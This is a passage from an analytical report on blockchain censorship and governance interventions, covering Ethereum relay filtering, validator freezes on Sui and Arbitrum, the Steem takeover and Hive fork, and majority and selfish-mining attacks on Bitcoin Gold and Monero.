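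Durfee and Lee conclude that the largest proposers value open access for its own sake, because the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less. That conclusion is open to doubt because MEV-Boost picks the highest bid it receives, so a validator connected to every relay would accept Titan's block only when it was the highest bid at that moment. Titan may have won more often in slots when every available block was worth little, which could explain the lower payments.

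### Delay and exclusion

One proposer can leave a transaction out, but the next may include it. If a fraction f of blocks is filtered, the transaction waits 1/(1 − f) blocks on average. At the 79% peak, that was just under five blocks, or 57 seconds. At 99%, it would be 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend* treats anything below about 99% as free of censorship. That threshold is generous, since a 20-minute delay could ruin a trade or cause a borrower to lose their collateral.

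The measured delay was smaller. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit MEV, found a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others. Every relay whose operator promised to comply with sanctions still let some sanctioned transactions through.

*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) says researchers generally use "censorship" to mean added delay. It found that in September 2025 builders left out an average of 8.3 transactions per block even though the fees on those transactions should have been high enough for inclusion. The average doesn't show why builders left them out, and some may have interfered with a more profitable trade.

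Only a boycott by validators with a majority of the stake could exclude a transaction permanently. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, warned of such a boycott when filtering passed half of all blocks. Validators that bought filtered blocks could still vote for other validators' unfiltered ones, and these votes kept Tornado Cash transactions on the chain. To join a boycott, those validators would have had to change how they voted, while they could filter just by continuing to use a popular relay.

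### After the delisting

The US Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, after a court had overturned earlier rulings on the case. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked deposits, balances and first-time users on three networks until June 2025. It found that the pools for large deposits had emptied first, and that activity had not recovered three months after the delisting. Three months is a short time, but the decline itself shows that legal risk deterred users far more than a delay of a few seconds could have.

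Some relays still filter because other addresses remain under sanctions. On one day in August 2026, relays that MEV Watch classes as filtering made about 39% of all deliveries. This doesn't mean that filtering has grown since the 27% of May 2023, because several relays can deliver the same block, and that day's 6,485 blocks produced 15,287 deliveries. One filtering relay delivered 56% of the blocks, but many of them also went through relays that don't filter, which a builder with a sanctioned transaction could still have used. The figures therefore measure how popular the filtering relays are, not how many blocks would have refused a sanctioned transaction.

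### Freezes, halts and a closed market

On other networks, the people in charge have deliberately acted together. The table includes Arbitrum, where a council rather than the validators made the decision. A dash means the sources cited below give no figure or name.

| Case | Who acted | Who asked | Time from trigger | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid, March 2025 | "A small set" of validators | — | Quorum in 2 minutes | Yes, count not given |
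| Sui freeze, May 2025 | "A large number" of validators | — | — | — |
| Sui recovery, May 2025 | Validators | Cetus | 7 days | 90.9% of stake in favour |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Council of 12 | — | About 3 days | 9 in favour |
| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Validators | — | — | — |

Hyperliquid is a blockchain built around an exchange for perpetual futures, which are bets on a token's price with no end date. On 26 March 2025, a trader exploited the exchange's rules to leave the exchange's own fund with a large bet against a token called JELLY. The token's price then rose 429% in an hour. Hyperliquid's validators reached a quorum in two minutes, according to Rekt News' *Hyperliquidate II*, and closed the JELLY market.

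They also set the price at which every open bet was settled, and the exchange's fund made a profit instead of a loss of about $10 million. Blockworks said this overrode the market and gave the fund protection no other trader had. The foundation behind Hyperliquid later refunded traders who had bet on a rise, using a higher price. AMBCrypto reports that the foundation's validators 2 to 5 tested a new public voting process three days later while validator 1 abstained, so the foundation ran at least five validators. The validators who made the decision were therefore not clearly independent of the party it benefited.

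On 22 May 2025, a thief took more than $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. To recover the money, many of Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million. At the time, validators with two thirds of Sui's stake had to approve each transaction, so those with slightly more than a third could freeze an account by refusing. On Ethereum, validators with the same share of stake could only have delayed the thief's transactions.

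Cetus then asked for a vote on returning the money. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) set out the rules, which counted votes by stake and excluded the foundation's own. Voting opened on 27 May and ended after 48 hours. According to Coinlive, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, 1.5% abstained and 7.2% did not take part, which leaves about 0.4% opposed. The rules required only that more than half of the stake vote yes or no and that yes votes outnumber no votes, so slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the plan.

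The vote authorised a software change that let a specified address act as each of the thief's two accounts, for one prewritten transaction each. Those transactions moved the money without the thief's signature. The rule against spending other people's tokens therefore holds only as long as validators are willing to run software that enforces it.

The money went to a wallet that requires four of six keys to spend from it. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec have two keys each. Any two of them can spend the money together, but no single party can spend it alone or block the other two, because blocking takes three keys.

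Arbitrum processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. After a thief stole at least $293 million from a service called Kelp on 18 April 2026, Arbitrum's Security Council moved 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, to a wallet that only a further governance decision can open. It announced the move on 21 April, saying that law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity. Nine of the council's 12 members voted for the move. Its emergency powers require nine signatures, so the other three may not have objected, though Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* treats the vote as a sign of division.

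In September 2026, the Cosmos Hub's validators halted their chain for more than 24 hours, as Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reported. An attacker had bought $20,199 worth of tokens on a related network, Neutron, and passed a proposal that let them drain two applications there. Neutron stopped first, and the Hub's halt then trapped 1.2 million ATOM, worth $2.2 million, in the attacker's account. Nobody else could use the Hub during the halt either. Terra's validators had also halted their chain during its collapse in 2022.

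### Theft reversed, and the same power in other hands

These interventions kept a lot of money from thieves. Sui's validators froze nearly three quarters of what Cetus had lost, and they published the change before applying it. Griff Green, a member of Arbitrum's council, defended the council's freeze. He described hours of debate and argued that doing nothing would have let the thief win.

Critics object that, whether or not the freezes so far were justified, anyone who can persuade or pressure the same people could use the same power. They would need to sway validators with about a third of the stake on Sui, or nine people on Arbitrum. The freeze by Arbitrum's council in April was an exceptional measure, but the council froze funds again after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as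 Hackers Drain Wallets*.

Users of a network that can't freeze anyone's funds are protected from its validators, but the Binance theft also shows that they have less protection from thieves. Companies that issue tokens tied to the dollar froze about $2.67 billion of them. No company controls bitcoin or ether, and at the time of one estimate the thieves still held more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion.

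The FBI published 608 Ethereum addresses and asked the node operators of THORChain, a network for swapping one blockchain's coins for another's, to block transactions linked to the theft. THORChain's co-founder Chad Barraford replied that investigators could already see all its data, but did not commit to blocking anything, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). Earlier that day, a technical fault had triggered an emergency pause that stopped most trading, including the thieves'. THORChain therefore had a way to halt trading for all users, even if its operators were unwilling to block particular ones.

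The procedure matters when the people deciding have something to gain. Sui excluded its foundation's votes, which was sensible because the recovery plan included a loan from the foundation to Cetus. Hyperliquid's validators protected the exchange's own fund, and an investigator known as ZachXBT asked why they had stopped a market manipulator but not North Korean hackers. But even Sui's vote came five days after the theft and was about what to do with money that validators had already frozen, so it could not check the freeze itself.

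Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the Sui vote with Ethereum's 2016 decision to reverse a theft from an investment fund called the DAO. Opponents of that decision kept the original chain running as a separate network, so Ethereum's users could reject the reversal without winning the vote. The Sui vote met too little opposition to test whether Sui's users could do the same.

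### Would large stakers join a boycott?

Validators could also shut out other validators to divide block rewards among fewer people. In *Rational Censorship Attack*, Yeo and Zhang (2025) describe how a validator could start this by publicly posting a contract that invites others to join a coalition. Once the members have enough voting power (at least half of the total), they ignore everyone else's blocks and messages. A member with voting power v then earns v/V of the rewards, where V is the coalition's total voting power. If the coalition has 60% of all voting power, a member with 6% earns 10% of the rewards.

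Yeo and Zhang prove that joining the coalition is each validator's best choice, because members lose nothing if it never forms and outsiders earn nothing if it does. They assume that validators care only about profit, join in random order and exclude too few others for the attack to be noticed. Detection would cause the token's price to collapse.

*A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) extends this model to a network with a few very large validators (whales) and many small ones (minnows). To avoid detection, the coalition has to admit at least k of the n validators. Suppose one whale has 40% of the voting power and a thousand minnows share the rest. If the coalition must admit 90% of validators, the whale has a 90% chance of getting in, and its share of rewards then rises to 0.40/0.94, or 42.6%. But it earns nothing if it is left out, so its expected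 share is 38.3%, less than the 40% it would earn honestly.

The result reverses if the coalition can escape notice with only half of the validators. Without the whale, it would often lack enough voting power and have to keep admitting members until the whale joined. The whale's expected share is then 45.3%.

Jiang and colleagues simulated Ethereum and Solana, with a threshold of half the voting power. They divided Ethereum's stake among 10,040 validators and found that whales lost money once the coalition had to admit about 5,781 validators. On Solana, whales lost money at about 425 of 1,397 validators. They conclude that whales might prevent the attack by refusing to join, in which case some concentration of stake would protect the network.

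Jiang and colleagues' figures for Ethereum weaken this conclusion. Their formulas imply two whales with about 15% of the voting power each, which matches the average of Lido and Binance in their data, and leave the minnows with 69%. Their theorem guarantees a loss for whales only when the coalition has at least 7,232 members, which is exactly the number of minnows needed to reach half the voting power. The minnows could therefore go ahead without the whales. Jiang and colleagues argue that minnows would find this difficult, but their model assumes that one public message is enough to coordinate everyone.

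The whales' loss also depends on the random order of joining, because a whale that could guarantee joining early would always gain. And the attack would be hard to hide on Ethereum, where the ledger shows which validators' votes are missing.

### Forced-inclusion lists

Ethereum's developers have designed a remedy for the kind of filtering that followed the Tornado Cash sanctions. Under fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL), each member of a 16-validator committee would publish a list of waiting transactions in every slot. The builder would have to include those transactions, and other validators would vote only for blocks that satisfied the lists they had received, according to *focil-devnet-0 spec*.

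Even if 80% of validators left a transaction off their lists, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of 16 randomly chosen validators included it. FOCIL would therefore have removed most of the delay that relays caused in 2022. It would not stop the boycott that Köppelmann described, because validators with a majority of the stake could ignore the lists and refuse to vote for blocks that followed them.

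*Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* proposes an alternative called FAIRFIL, which would leave builders most of their freedom to profit from how they order transactions. It argues that taking away too much of that freedom could threaten Ethereum's long-term viability, but concedes that this risk is hard to measure.

FOCIL has wide support, but its release date is uncertain. Developers moved it out of the Glamsterdam upgrade to make that upgrade smaller, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026), and later made it the main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá. When the *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* was written, teams had built prototypes for 8 of Ethereum's 11 main programs. They planned to launch the first dedicated test network on 31 August 2026. The official *Hegotá* page gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date for the upgrade.

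On 26 November 2026, developers discussed dropping FOCIL to work on protecting Ethereum from quantum computers, which might one day forge its signatures. Caspar Schwarz-Schilling of the research group Ethlabs, who had campaigned for FOCIL, now wants to postpone it for this reason. The developers made no decision and planned to review Hegotá's contents about two weeks later, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

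## How were delegated networks taken over by vote?

On some networks, a party that wants control can elect new validators instead of persuading the existing ones. Justin Sun, founder of the TRON blockchain, did this on 2 March 2020 on Steem, a network built around a blogging site. His side replaced all 20 elected block producers in less than an hour, partly by voting with tokens that three exchanges held for their customers. Much of Steem's community then left for a copy of the network called Hive.

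### How 30% of the tokens can win every seat

In delegated proof of stake, token holders elect a small, fixed number of block producers, who take turns making blocks. If enough producers agree, they can also change the network's rules. Steem has 20 elected producers plus one seat that rotates among lower-ranked candidates, and 17 of the 21 must approve a rule change. EOS requires 15 of 21, and TRON requires 19 of 27.

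Producers also have power over individual accounts. In November 2018, 16 of the 21 EOS producers settled a dispute over who owned one user's account by approving a new key for it, according to *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023). Chao Li of Beijing Jiaotong University led this study and two others that reconstruct elections from the networks' public ledgers.

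Steem and EOS use a form of approval voting in which a holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the full weight of the holder's staked tokens. Suppose four groups have 100 million staked tokens between them and each supports its own 20 candidates.

| Group | Tokens (million) | Seats under approval voting | Seats if each token counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 6 |
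| B | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Under approval voting, each of A's candidates gets 30 million votes and no other candidate gets more than 25 million, so A wins every seat with 30% of the tokens. TRON uses cumulative voting, so holders must divide their tokens among their candidates. If each group divides its tokens evenly among the number of candidates in the last column, every winner gets 5 million votes. Even D could then block a rule change that needs approval from 17 of the 20 producers.

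B, C and D could defeat A under approval voting by supporting the same candidates, but they would have to agree on a list. Jeong (2023), in *Centralized Decentralization*, calculates how much stake an attacker needs when the defenders do manage to unite. With n seats, k producers needed for a rule change and v votes per account, the attacker needs at least

max(k, v) / max(n − k + 1, v)

times the defenders' stake. For Steem's 20 elected seats, k is 17 and v is 30, so the attacker only has to match the defenders. If each account had four votes, the attacker would need 17/4, or 4.25 times as much. The defenders could put their full weight behind four candidates, which is enough to block, while the attacker would have to spread its tokens across 17. Reducing the limit to one vote per account would give no further protection.

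### Vote trading on EOS

Approval voting also lets producers vote for one another without giving up any votes for themselves. Suppose 16 producers each have 2 million tokens. If each votes only for itself, each gets 2 million votes, but if they all vote for the whole group, each gets 32 million. Under cumulative voting, trading votes this way would gain them nothing, because each vote for another producer would be one fewer for themselves. The small number of seats makes such a deal easy to arrange, and the public ledger lets every member check that the others are keeping to it.

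In September 2018, a leaked spreadsheet suggested that EOS producers had made deals like this. It appeared to come from Huobi, an exchange that was also a block producer. The Block's *Leak reveals collusion on EOS blockchain* reported that Huobi was voting for 20 of the 21 producers and that 16 of them were apparently voting for Huobi in return. The spreadsheet also seemed to show Huobi receiving 1,116 EOS in exchange for votes. Huobi and the 16 would have made a group of 17, two more than a rule change required, although the spreadsheet does not show that they ever coordinated on one.

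Huobi denied having financial dealings with the listed producers but did not comment on whether the spreadsheet was authentic, according to CryptoGlobe (2018). Brendan Blumer, chief executive of Block.one, which developed EOS, called the claims "unverified" and noted the denials in *Statement* (2018). He said Block.one might vote alongside other holders to protect the election. That would have brought a founder's tokens into the election, which Steem's producers later tried to prevent on their own network.

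The ledger provides better evidence of reciprocal votes than of payments. *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (2022) found that four EOS candidates, games.eos, eos.fish, starteosiobp and dilidilifans, all supported one another. In three of the six pairs, one vote went through a proxy, an account that votes on behalf of others, and in the other three both votes did. A voter who checked only direct votes between candidates would therefore have missed the reciprocal support in all six pairs. However, candidates may support each other because they respect each other's work, and the ledger cannot show a private payment, so the claim that Huobi sold votes still rests on the spreadsheet.

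No single voter dominated EOS at the time. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, removed each voter's votes in turn and recalculated the election results. From August 2018 to February 2020, no voter on EOS, Steem or TRON could change more than about 20% of the seats. On EOS, that is about four seats, fewer than the seven needed to block a rule change. Producers who voted for each other could have gained power as a group that none of them had alone.

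### The freeze on Steem

Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, had created tokens for itself at the start. According to Li's studies, these made up about 20% of the supply. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations governed by token votes, says Sun acquired 30%. Only about half of all STEEM was staked, so if the 20% figure is right and all of these tokens were staked, they would have made up about two fifths of the voting power. That would probably have been enough to elect every producer against a divided opposition.

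Steemit had promised not to vote with these tokens. One community member told Brave New Coin that the company had never voted with them, but the ledger shows that its main account voted for producers in 2016 and stopped that August. In February 2020, Sun's TRON Foundation bought the company without making the same promise.

On 24 February, Steem's leading producers, known as witnesses, installed a software change that stopped five accounts connected with Steemit from voting or transferring tokens. Jeong describes this as a covert but reversible way to get a new promise from TRON. Sun then said in a blog post that he would not vote with the tokens. Even so, the witnesses had frozen tokens that their buyer had not yet used against them, and Sun later called the witnesses "malicious hackers".

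### Forty-four minutes on 2 March

Sun's side could not use the frozen tokens to vote for unfreezing them, so it needed other votes. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked STEEM worth $7,469,573. They and six other accounts assigned their voting power to a single proxy. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex had together staked more than 42 million STEEM. These were probably the same tokens, valued at about 18 cents each.

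Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had had almost no support. Approval voting gave each of them the full weight of the exchanges' tokens, so 42 million tokens produced 840 million votes. All 20 won seats, and each of the original witnesses fell 20 places in the rankings. In the last nine minutes, the new witnesses removed the freeze, and Steemit began using its tokens to vote for them too.

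The exchanges' tokens were decisive, since the ledger shows that Steemit's frozen tokens joined the vote only after the seats had changed hands. Jeong instead describes Sun as winning with his own stake. If Steem had allowed four votes per account, Jeong's formula implies that holders of just under 10 million tokens, all voting for the same four candidates, could have stopped holders of 42 million from gaining control.

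Opponents responded quickly, and within a day users had made nearly 40,000 changes to votes and proxies, a hundred times the usual number. Many followed a list of candidates that a well-known member had posted. By 3 March, Binance and Huobi had withdrawn their votes and six former witnesses were back in the top 20, according to *The Steem News @ 3 March 2020* (2020), a community bulletin. Sun's side then had at most 14 elected seats, too few to change the rules again. But the freeze was already gone, and Sun's opponents would have needed 17 producers to restore it.

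### Votes that customers did not give

An exchange can vote with its customers' tokens without asking them, even if they deposited the tokens only to trade. Jeong reports that the exchanges used customers' tokens in the Steem election, then withdrew their votes and apologised. Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

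Steem released staked tokens in 13 weekly instalments, so the exchanges had locked up assets that customers might want back at any time, and withdrawing their votes did not free the tokens immediately. Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months.

In *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified a group of eight accounts behind the takeover that used the same proxy. Three belonged to exchanges, and three were among the accounts that the witnesses had frozen. Of the eight, only Steemit's main account had voted for producers before. Users knew that the exchanges and Steemit held a lot of tokens but generally thought of them as neutral.

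This makes measures of concentration that count only active voters less reliable. In the same study, Li and colleagues credited each block to the voters who had supported its producer, in proportion to their stake. Before the takeover, at least 49 voters were needed to account for more than half of the blocks, but on the day of the takeover, two were enough. In practice there was only one decision-maker, because the accounts behind the new witnesses all used the same proxy. Neither the earlier count of 49 nor the list of 20 separate witnesses showed how much power the inactive tokens could have.

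The share of STEEM that was staked rose from about 50% to 65% that month. Li and colleagues suggest that Sun's side may have used 15% of the supply to take over, but that figure is uncertain because it would also include tokens that opponents staked in response. Exchanges also stake for customers on Ethereum, but there they vote directly on blocks, whereas on Steem they could choose every elected producer.

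### What the Hive fork restored

On 20 March, the former witnesses and their supporters split from Steem and started Hive, a move called a hard fork. Hive kept Steem's history up to that point but excluded Steemit's original tokens, which achieved what the February freeze had failed to do. Sun could still control Steem, but his purchase gave him no votes on Hive from those tokens.

Most of the old leadership moved to Hive, where 25 of the 27 leading producers continued making blocks after the takeover. On Steem, only one of the 20 new producers had made a block before the takeover. Most of Steem's largest voters left within one or two months, according to Li and colleagues. Their study covers producers and voters, not ordinary readers and writers.

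The table gives the smallest number of voters who together accounted for more than half of the blocks.

| Time | Steem | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 March 2020 | 49 | — |
| Day of the takeover | 2 | — |
| Just before the fork | 14 | — |
| Just after the fork | 5 | 29 |

Hive was less concentrated than the Steem network its members had left, but more concentrated than Steem had been before the takeover. The gap between the two networks was still large a year later. On a second measure in the study, normalised entropy, they returned to similar levels after about five months. This measure covers only the 100 largest voters in each network's history and shows how evenly blocks are divided among those still active, so a few voters with equal power would score well even though they could easily act together.

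Elections may not have been competitive even after the old witnesses returned. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had found that Steem's producers changed little and that a few large holders might control their seats. Most leading producers and voters also had financial dealings with one another. Of the 73,430 accounts in the 2024 study's voting data, just over half had only ever supported one set of candidates. These findings cast doubt on the claim in *Why No Consensus on Consensus?* (2026) that voters constantly monitor producers and hold them to account by moving their votes.

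The fork also could not recover anything that was not on the ledger. Sun still owned Steemit Inc., though its lead blockchain developer and head of communications had resigned. Users who moved had to rebuild without the company, and those who stayed lost many of their readers. The old network's new producers kept control of anything the departing members left there. Jeong reports that these producers later seized tokens from some former witnesses.

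Hive's founders could leave because they could copy the software and the ledger, and because enough producers and voters were willing to go with them. Their solution also took voting power from an owner, Sun, without his consent. Users who thought that was unfair could stay on Steem, but only under the producers he had installed.

A later dispute on EOS ended without a split. In December 2021, Block.one planned to transfer its original tokens, about 6% of the EOS supply, to another company. The leading producers voted to stop Block.one from controlling the tokens. Elected producers on Steem had also taken control of tokens they did not own, but on EOS nobody replaced the producers and their decision stood. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOS's greater resistance to takeovers. Block.one's smaller stake may also have mattered, since its share of the supply was less than a third of Steemit's.

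## What do majority attacks on small networks show?

The best-known majority attacks happened on proof-of-work networks, where an attacker needs computing power instead of stake. Over four days in May 2018, attackers reversed payments worth more than $17 million on Bitcoin Gold, a small network. In 2025 the Qubic project claimed a majority of the mining power on Monero, a larger network, but its measured average share was less than a quarter. An outsider can gain a lot of power over a small network cheaply by renting mining machines or paying their owners a bonus. There seems to be no equally well-documented case of an outsider buying a majority of stake and using it to reverse payments.

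### How a majority reverses a payment

Suppose an attacker with most of a network's mining power deposits 10,000 coins at an exchange, and the deposit enters the chain in block 100. The attacker secretly mines a second branch, starting after block 99, in which the same coins go to another of its own accounts. Meanwhile, the exchange waits for a few more blocks, accepts the deposit and lets the attacker trade the coins for bitcoin and withdraw it. The attacker then publishes its branch, which is longer than the public one because the attacker has most of the mining power. Other miners' software switches to the longer branch. The deposit disappears from the ledger, so the attacker has both the 10,000 coins and the bitcoin.

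This is a double spend. The switch from one branch to another is a reorganisation, and its depth is the number of public blocks that drop out of the chain. A majority can also ignore all blocks mined by others, which lets it collect every reward and block any transaction. The security firm Halborn points out that a majority can't spend other people's coins, because it doesn't have their private keys. The usual victims are therefore exchanges that have just handed something over in return for a payment, and they can protect themselves by pausing deposits and withdrawals.

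### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

Bitcoin Gold is an offshoot of Bitcoin. Ethereum Classic kept Ethereum's original history when Ethereum reversed the DAO theft in 2016. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) lists the attacks on Bitcoin Gold. The loss figure for the January 2019 attack on Ethereum Classic comes from The Hacker News (2019), and the depth comes from ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack*. A dash means that none of the sources cited here or below gives a figure.

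| Network | Date | Depth in blocks | Payments reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | 16–19 May 2018 | — | More than $17 million |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | More than 100 | 219,500 ETC, about $1.1 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | Late January 2020 | About 15, twice | About $70,000 |
| Ethereum Classic | August 2020 | About 3,600 | — |

Ved writes in *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* that the August 2020 attack replaced more than 4,000 blocks, but gives a range of block numbers that contains only about 3,600. Even the lower figure is about half a day of history, far longer than an exchange normally waits before accepting a deposit. The attack came after a major mining pool went offline, which made the remaining miners easier to outpace.

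By mid-February 2020, a monitoring system had recorded eight reorganisations on Bitcoin Gold, with double spends worth about $120,000. Four attacks on the network looked like counterattacks, though the evidence was still preliminary. In a counterattack, the victim mines on the original branch until it overtakes the attacker's. Moroz and colleagues model this as a war of attrition, where each side keeps spending in the hope that the other will give up first. A victim that can credibly threaten to fight back may deter an attack, but it has to notice the attack in time and find enough mining power.

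### Why a rented majority is cheap

*Majority is Not Required* (2023) reports that attackers used rented mining power against both networks in 2020 and stole assets worth millions of dollars. Someone who rents machines for a day has no large investment in the coin, so the paper uses these cases to counter the common argument that anyone able to attack a coin must have invested so much in it that a fall in its price would ruin them.

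Renting the mining power may cost an attacker little on balance, because block rewards can offset the rent. Miners keep joining a network as long as mining pays, so together they spend nearly as much as they earn. In August 2025, Monero's miners earned about $120,000 a day, according to Ved. Matching all of them for six hours would therefore cost about $30,000. If the attack succeeds, the network accepts the attacker's branch, which pays the attacker about $30,000 in block rewards.

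Suppose that rented machines cost 20% more than this and that the coin's price falls by 10% after the attack. The attacker pays $36,000 in rent and sells the rewards for $27,000, so the attack costs $9,000. The attacker would profit by reversing any payment above $10,000. Drawing on earlier work by Budish, Moroz and colleagues also argue that block rewards can make an attack cheap if enough computing power is for rent.

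The last condition explains why small networks are the usual targets. Many coins share a puzzle, or use one that common hardware can solve, so a small network may attract only a small fraction of the machines that could mine it. On Bitcoin, an attacker would struggle to find enough machines. Bitcoin Gold's developers saw this weakness, and five days after the 2018 attacks they proposed a new puzzle to shut out attackers who had gathered computing power for the old one. Attackers were reversing payments on Bitcoin Gold again by January 2020.

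### How Qubic recruited Monero's miners

Monero is a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Its mining puzzle, RandomX, runs well on ordinary computer processors, so people can mine without buying special machines. They can also switch to another coin or pool whenever it pays better.

Qubic, led by Sergey Ivancheglo, is a separate blockchain with its own token, QUBIC. In May 2025 it began directing its miners' computers to mine Monero. It sold the Monero they earned, used the money to buy and destroy QUBIC, and paid the miners in QUBIC. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, report that some of the proceeds also funded bonuses. A miner could therefore earn more through Qubic than by mining Monero directly, as long as QUBIC's price did not fall.

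The bonus worked because each miner's choice had almost no effect on the outcome. A miner with one ten-thousandth of Monero's mining power earned about $12 a day. A 10% bonus would add $1.20, while joining Qubic would raise its share by only 0.01 percentage points. Even a miner who would lose money if Monero failed had little reason to refuse. Dan Dadybayo, an analyst at Unstoppable Wallet, said that miners might "voluntarily surrender the network" for a better deal.

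Qubic's share of Monero's mining power rose from less than 2% on 18 May to more than 27% in late July, according to The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025). Qubic was briefly the largest pool. DL News (2025) put the peak higher, at up to 40%, and a later DL News article put it at about 45%. Monero users then organised a boycott, which reduced Qubic's share to 10–15% by the end of July. The boycott didn't last, and within two weeks Qubic had enough power to disrupt the network.

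Dadybayo estimated that a majority would cost $7,000 to $10,000 a day. That is too little to rent the machines, since by his figure all miners together earned about $130,000 a day. It makes more sense as a bonus for miners who would be working anyway. Divided among half of the miners, it would raise their income by 11% to 15%.

Deshe argues in *The Qubic Minority Report* that some of Qubic's power came from new machines rather than existing Monero miners. If Qubic had only persuaded existing miners to withhold blocks, the network's apparent mining power would have fallen. It stayed level, so Deshe infers that Qubic added about 5% from new machines.

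### The claim of a majority

In July, Ivancheglo announced that Qubic would take 51% of Monero's mining power in August as an "economic demo". On 12 August, Qubic (2025) said in a press release that it had succeeded. It had caused a six-block reorganisation, and about 60 blocks had dropped out of the chain. Several exchanges stopped Monero withdrawals, and Monero's price fell by about 11% in a day.

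The same press release described selfish mining, which doesn't need a majority. The selfish miner keeps a block it finds secret and starts work on the next one. When other miners publish a competing block, the selfish miner releases its own longer branch, and their block becomes a wasted block, or orphan. By a formula that Lee and Kim use, a selfish miner that loses every tie does better than an honest one only if it has more than a third of the mining power. With 40%, it would have about 48% of the blocks in the chain.

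A selfish miner's share of the blocks on the chain can therefore exaggerate its share of the mining power. ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report* repeats Qubic's claim to have mined 80% of all blocks in two hours, which would be about 48 of 60. If other miners had found 60 blocks in that time and 48 of those had been discarded, Qubic would have needed only 44% of the mining power.

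ChainCatcher also reports that Qubic mined about 750 XMR, Monero's currency, "during this period". That period can't be the two hours, because the whole network issues only about 430 XMR a day. If it was the week for which Qubic was paying its miners, Qubic received about a quarter of the new coins.

Ricardo Spagni, a leading Monero contributor, argued that if Qubic had really controlled a majority of the mining power, it would have kept going, taken all the rewards and driven other miners out. The Defiant's *Monero Faces Network Reorg as Community Split over Qubic's Role* also quotes BitMEX Research, which doubted that Qubic had a majority and found no evidence of a double spend.

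Qubic's founder gave Deshe the details of the wallet that received Qubic's rewards, which let him prove which blocks had paid Qubic. Between noon on 11 August and noon on 12 August, Qubic mined 250 of the 699 blocks in the chain, or 36%. After allowing for selfish mining, Deshe estimated Qubic's share of the mining power at between 28% and 35% and judged a majority implausible. Qubic's community had paid for the analysis, but it contradicted Qubic's main claim, and Deshe published the data and a program for checking them.

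### Eleven weeks of measurements

Lee and Kim examined a much longer period, from August to mid-October 2025. Monero blocks don't record who mined them, so the researchers combined three kinds of data. They collected blocks and orphaned blocks from Monero nodes, checked Qubic's public mining instructions every five seconds during the last three weeks of that period, and obtained records from Monero users who had been monitoring Qubic's traffic.

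The researchers first identified Qubic's blocks by patterns in a field that miners can fill as they like. Of the 13,000 blocks they found this way, 12,989 also appeared in the users' records. Qubic later disclosed keys that showed which rewards it had received, and this evidence supported the results. In total, the researchers attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, including orphans, for an average share of 23.4%.

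Qubic's share never reached 51% over a full day or week, though in a few individual hours it came close to half or slightly exceeded it. Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour, so a miner with a third of the mining power would, by luck, find at least half of an hour's blocks about once a day. Some orphaned blocks may be missing from the data, since 93 of Qubic's own were known only from the users' records. Leaving out those 93 hardly changed the results.

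Qubic mined selfishly only some of the time. To find when, Lee and Kim looked for periods of at least four hours with two or more orphans in every hour, and joined periods that were close together. They found ten such periods, in which Qubic's share averaged 28.3%. Qubic sometimes released hidden blocks when it was one block ahead and sometimes when it was two ahead, which was safer. At nine heights, it mined two competing blocks of its own and lost one of them, probably because of a mistake in coordinating its miners.

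A pool could have a good reason to alternate between attacking and mining honestly. Orphaned blocks slow the growth of the chain, and Monero's rules then make the puzzle easier. If the pool returns to honest mining at that point, it finds blocks with less work. Lee and Kim estimated this benefit by recalculating how hard the puzzle would have been without the slowdown.

| | Blocks compared with honest mining |
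|---|---|
| Ten selfish periods | −410.7 |
| Intervals after them | −49.3 |
| Total | −460.0 |

Qubic gained about 462 blocks from the easier puzzle but still earned 4.0% less than it should have earned from honest mining. Without those blocks, the loss would have been about 8%. The researchers repeated their search with 80 definitions of a selfish period, and Qubic earned less than its share during those periods under every definition.

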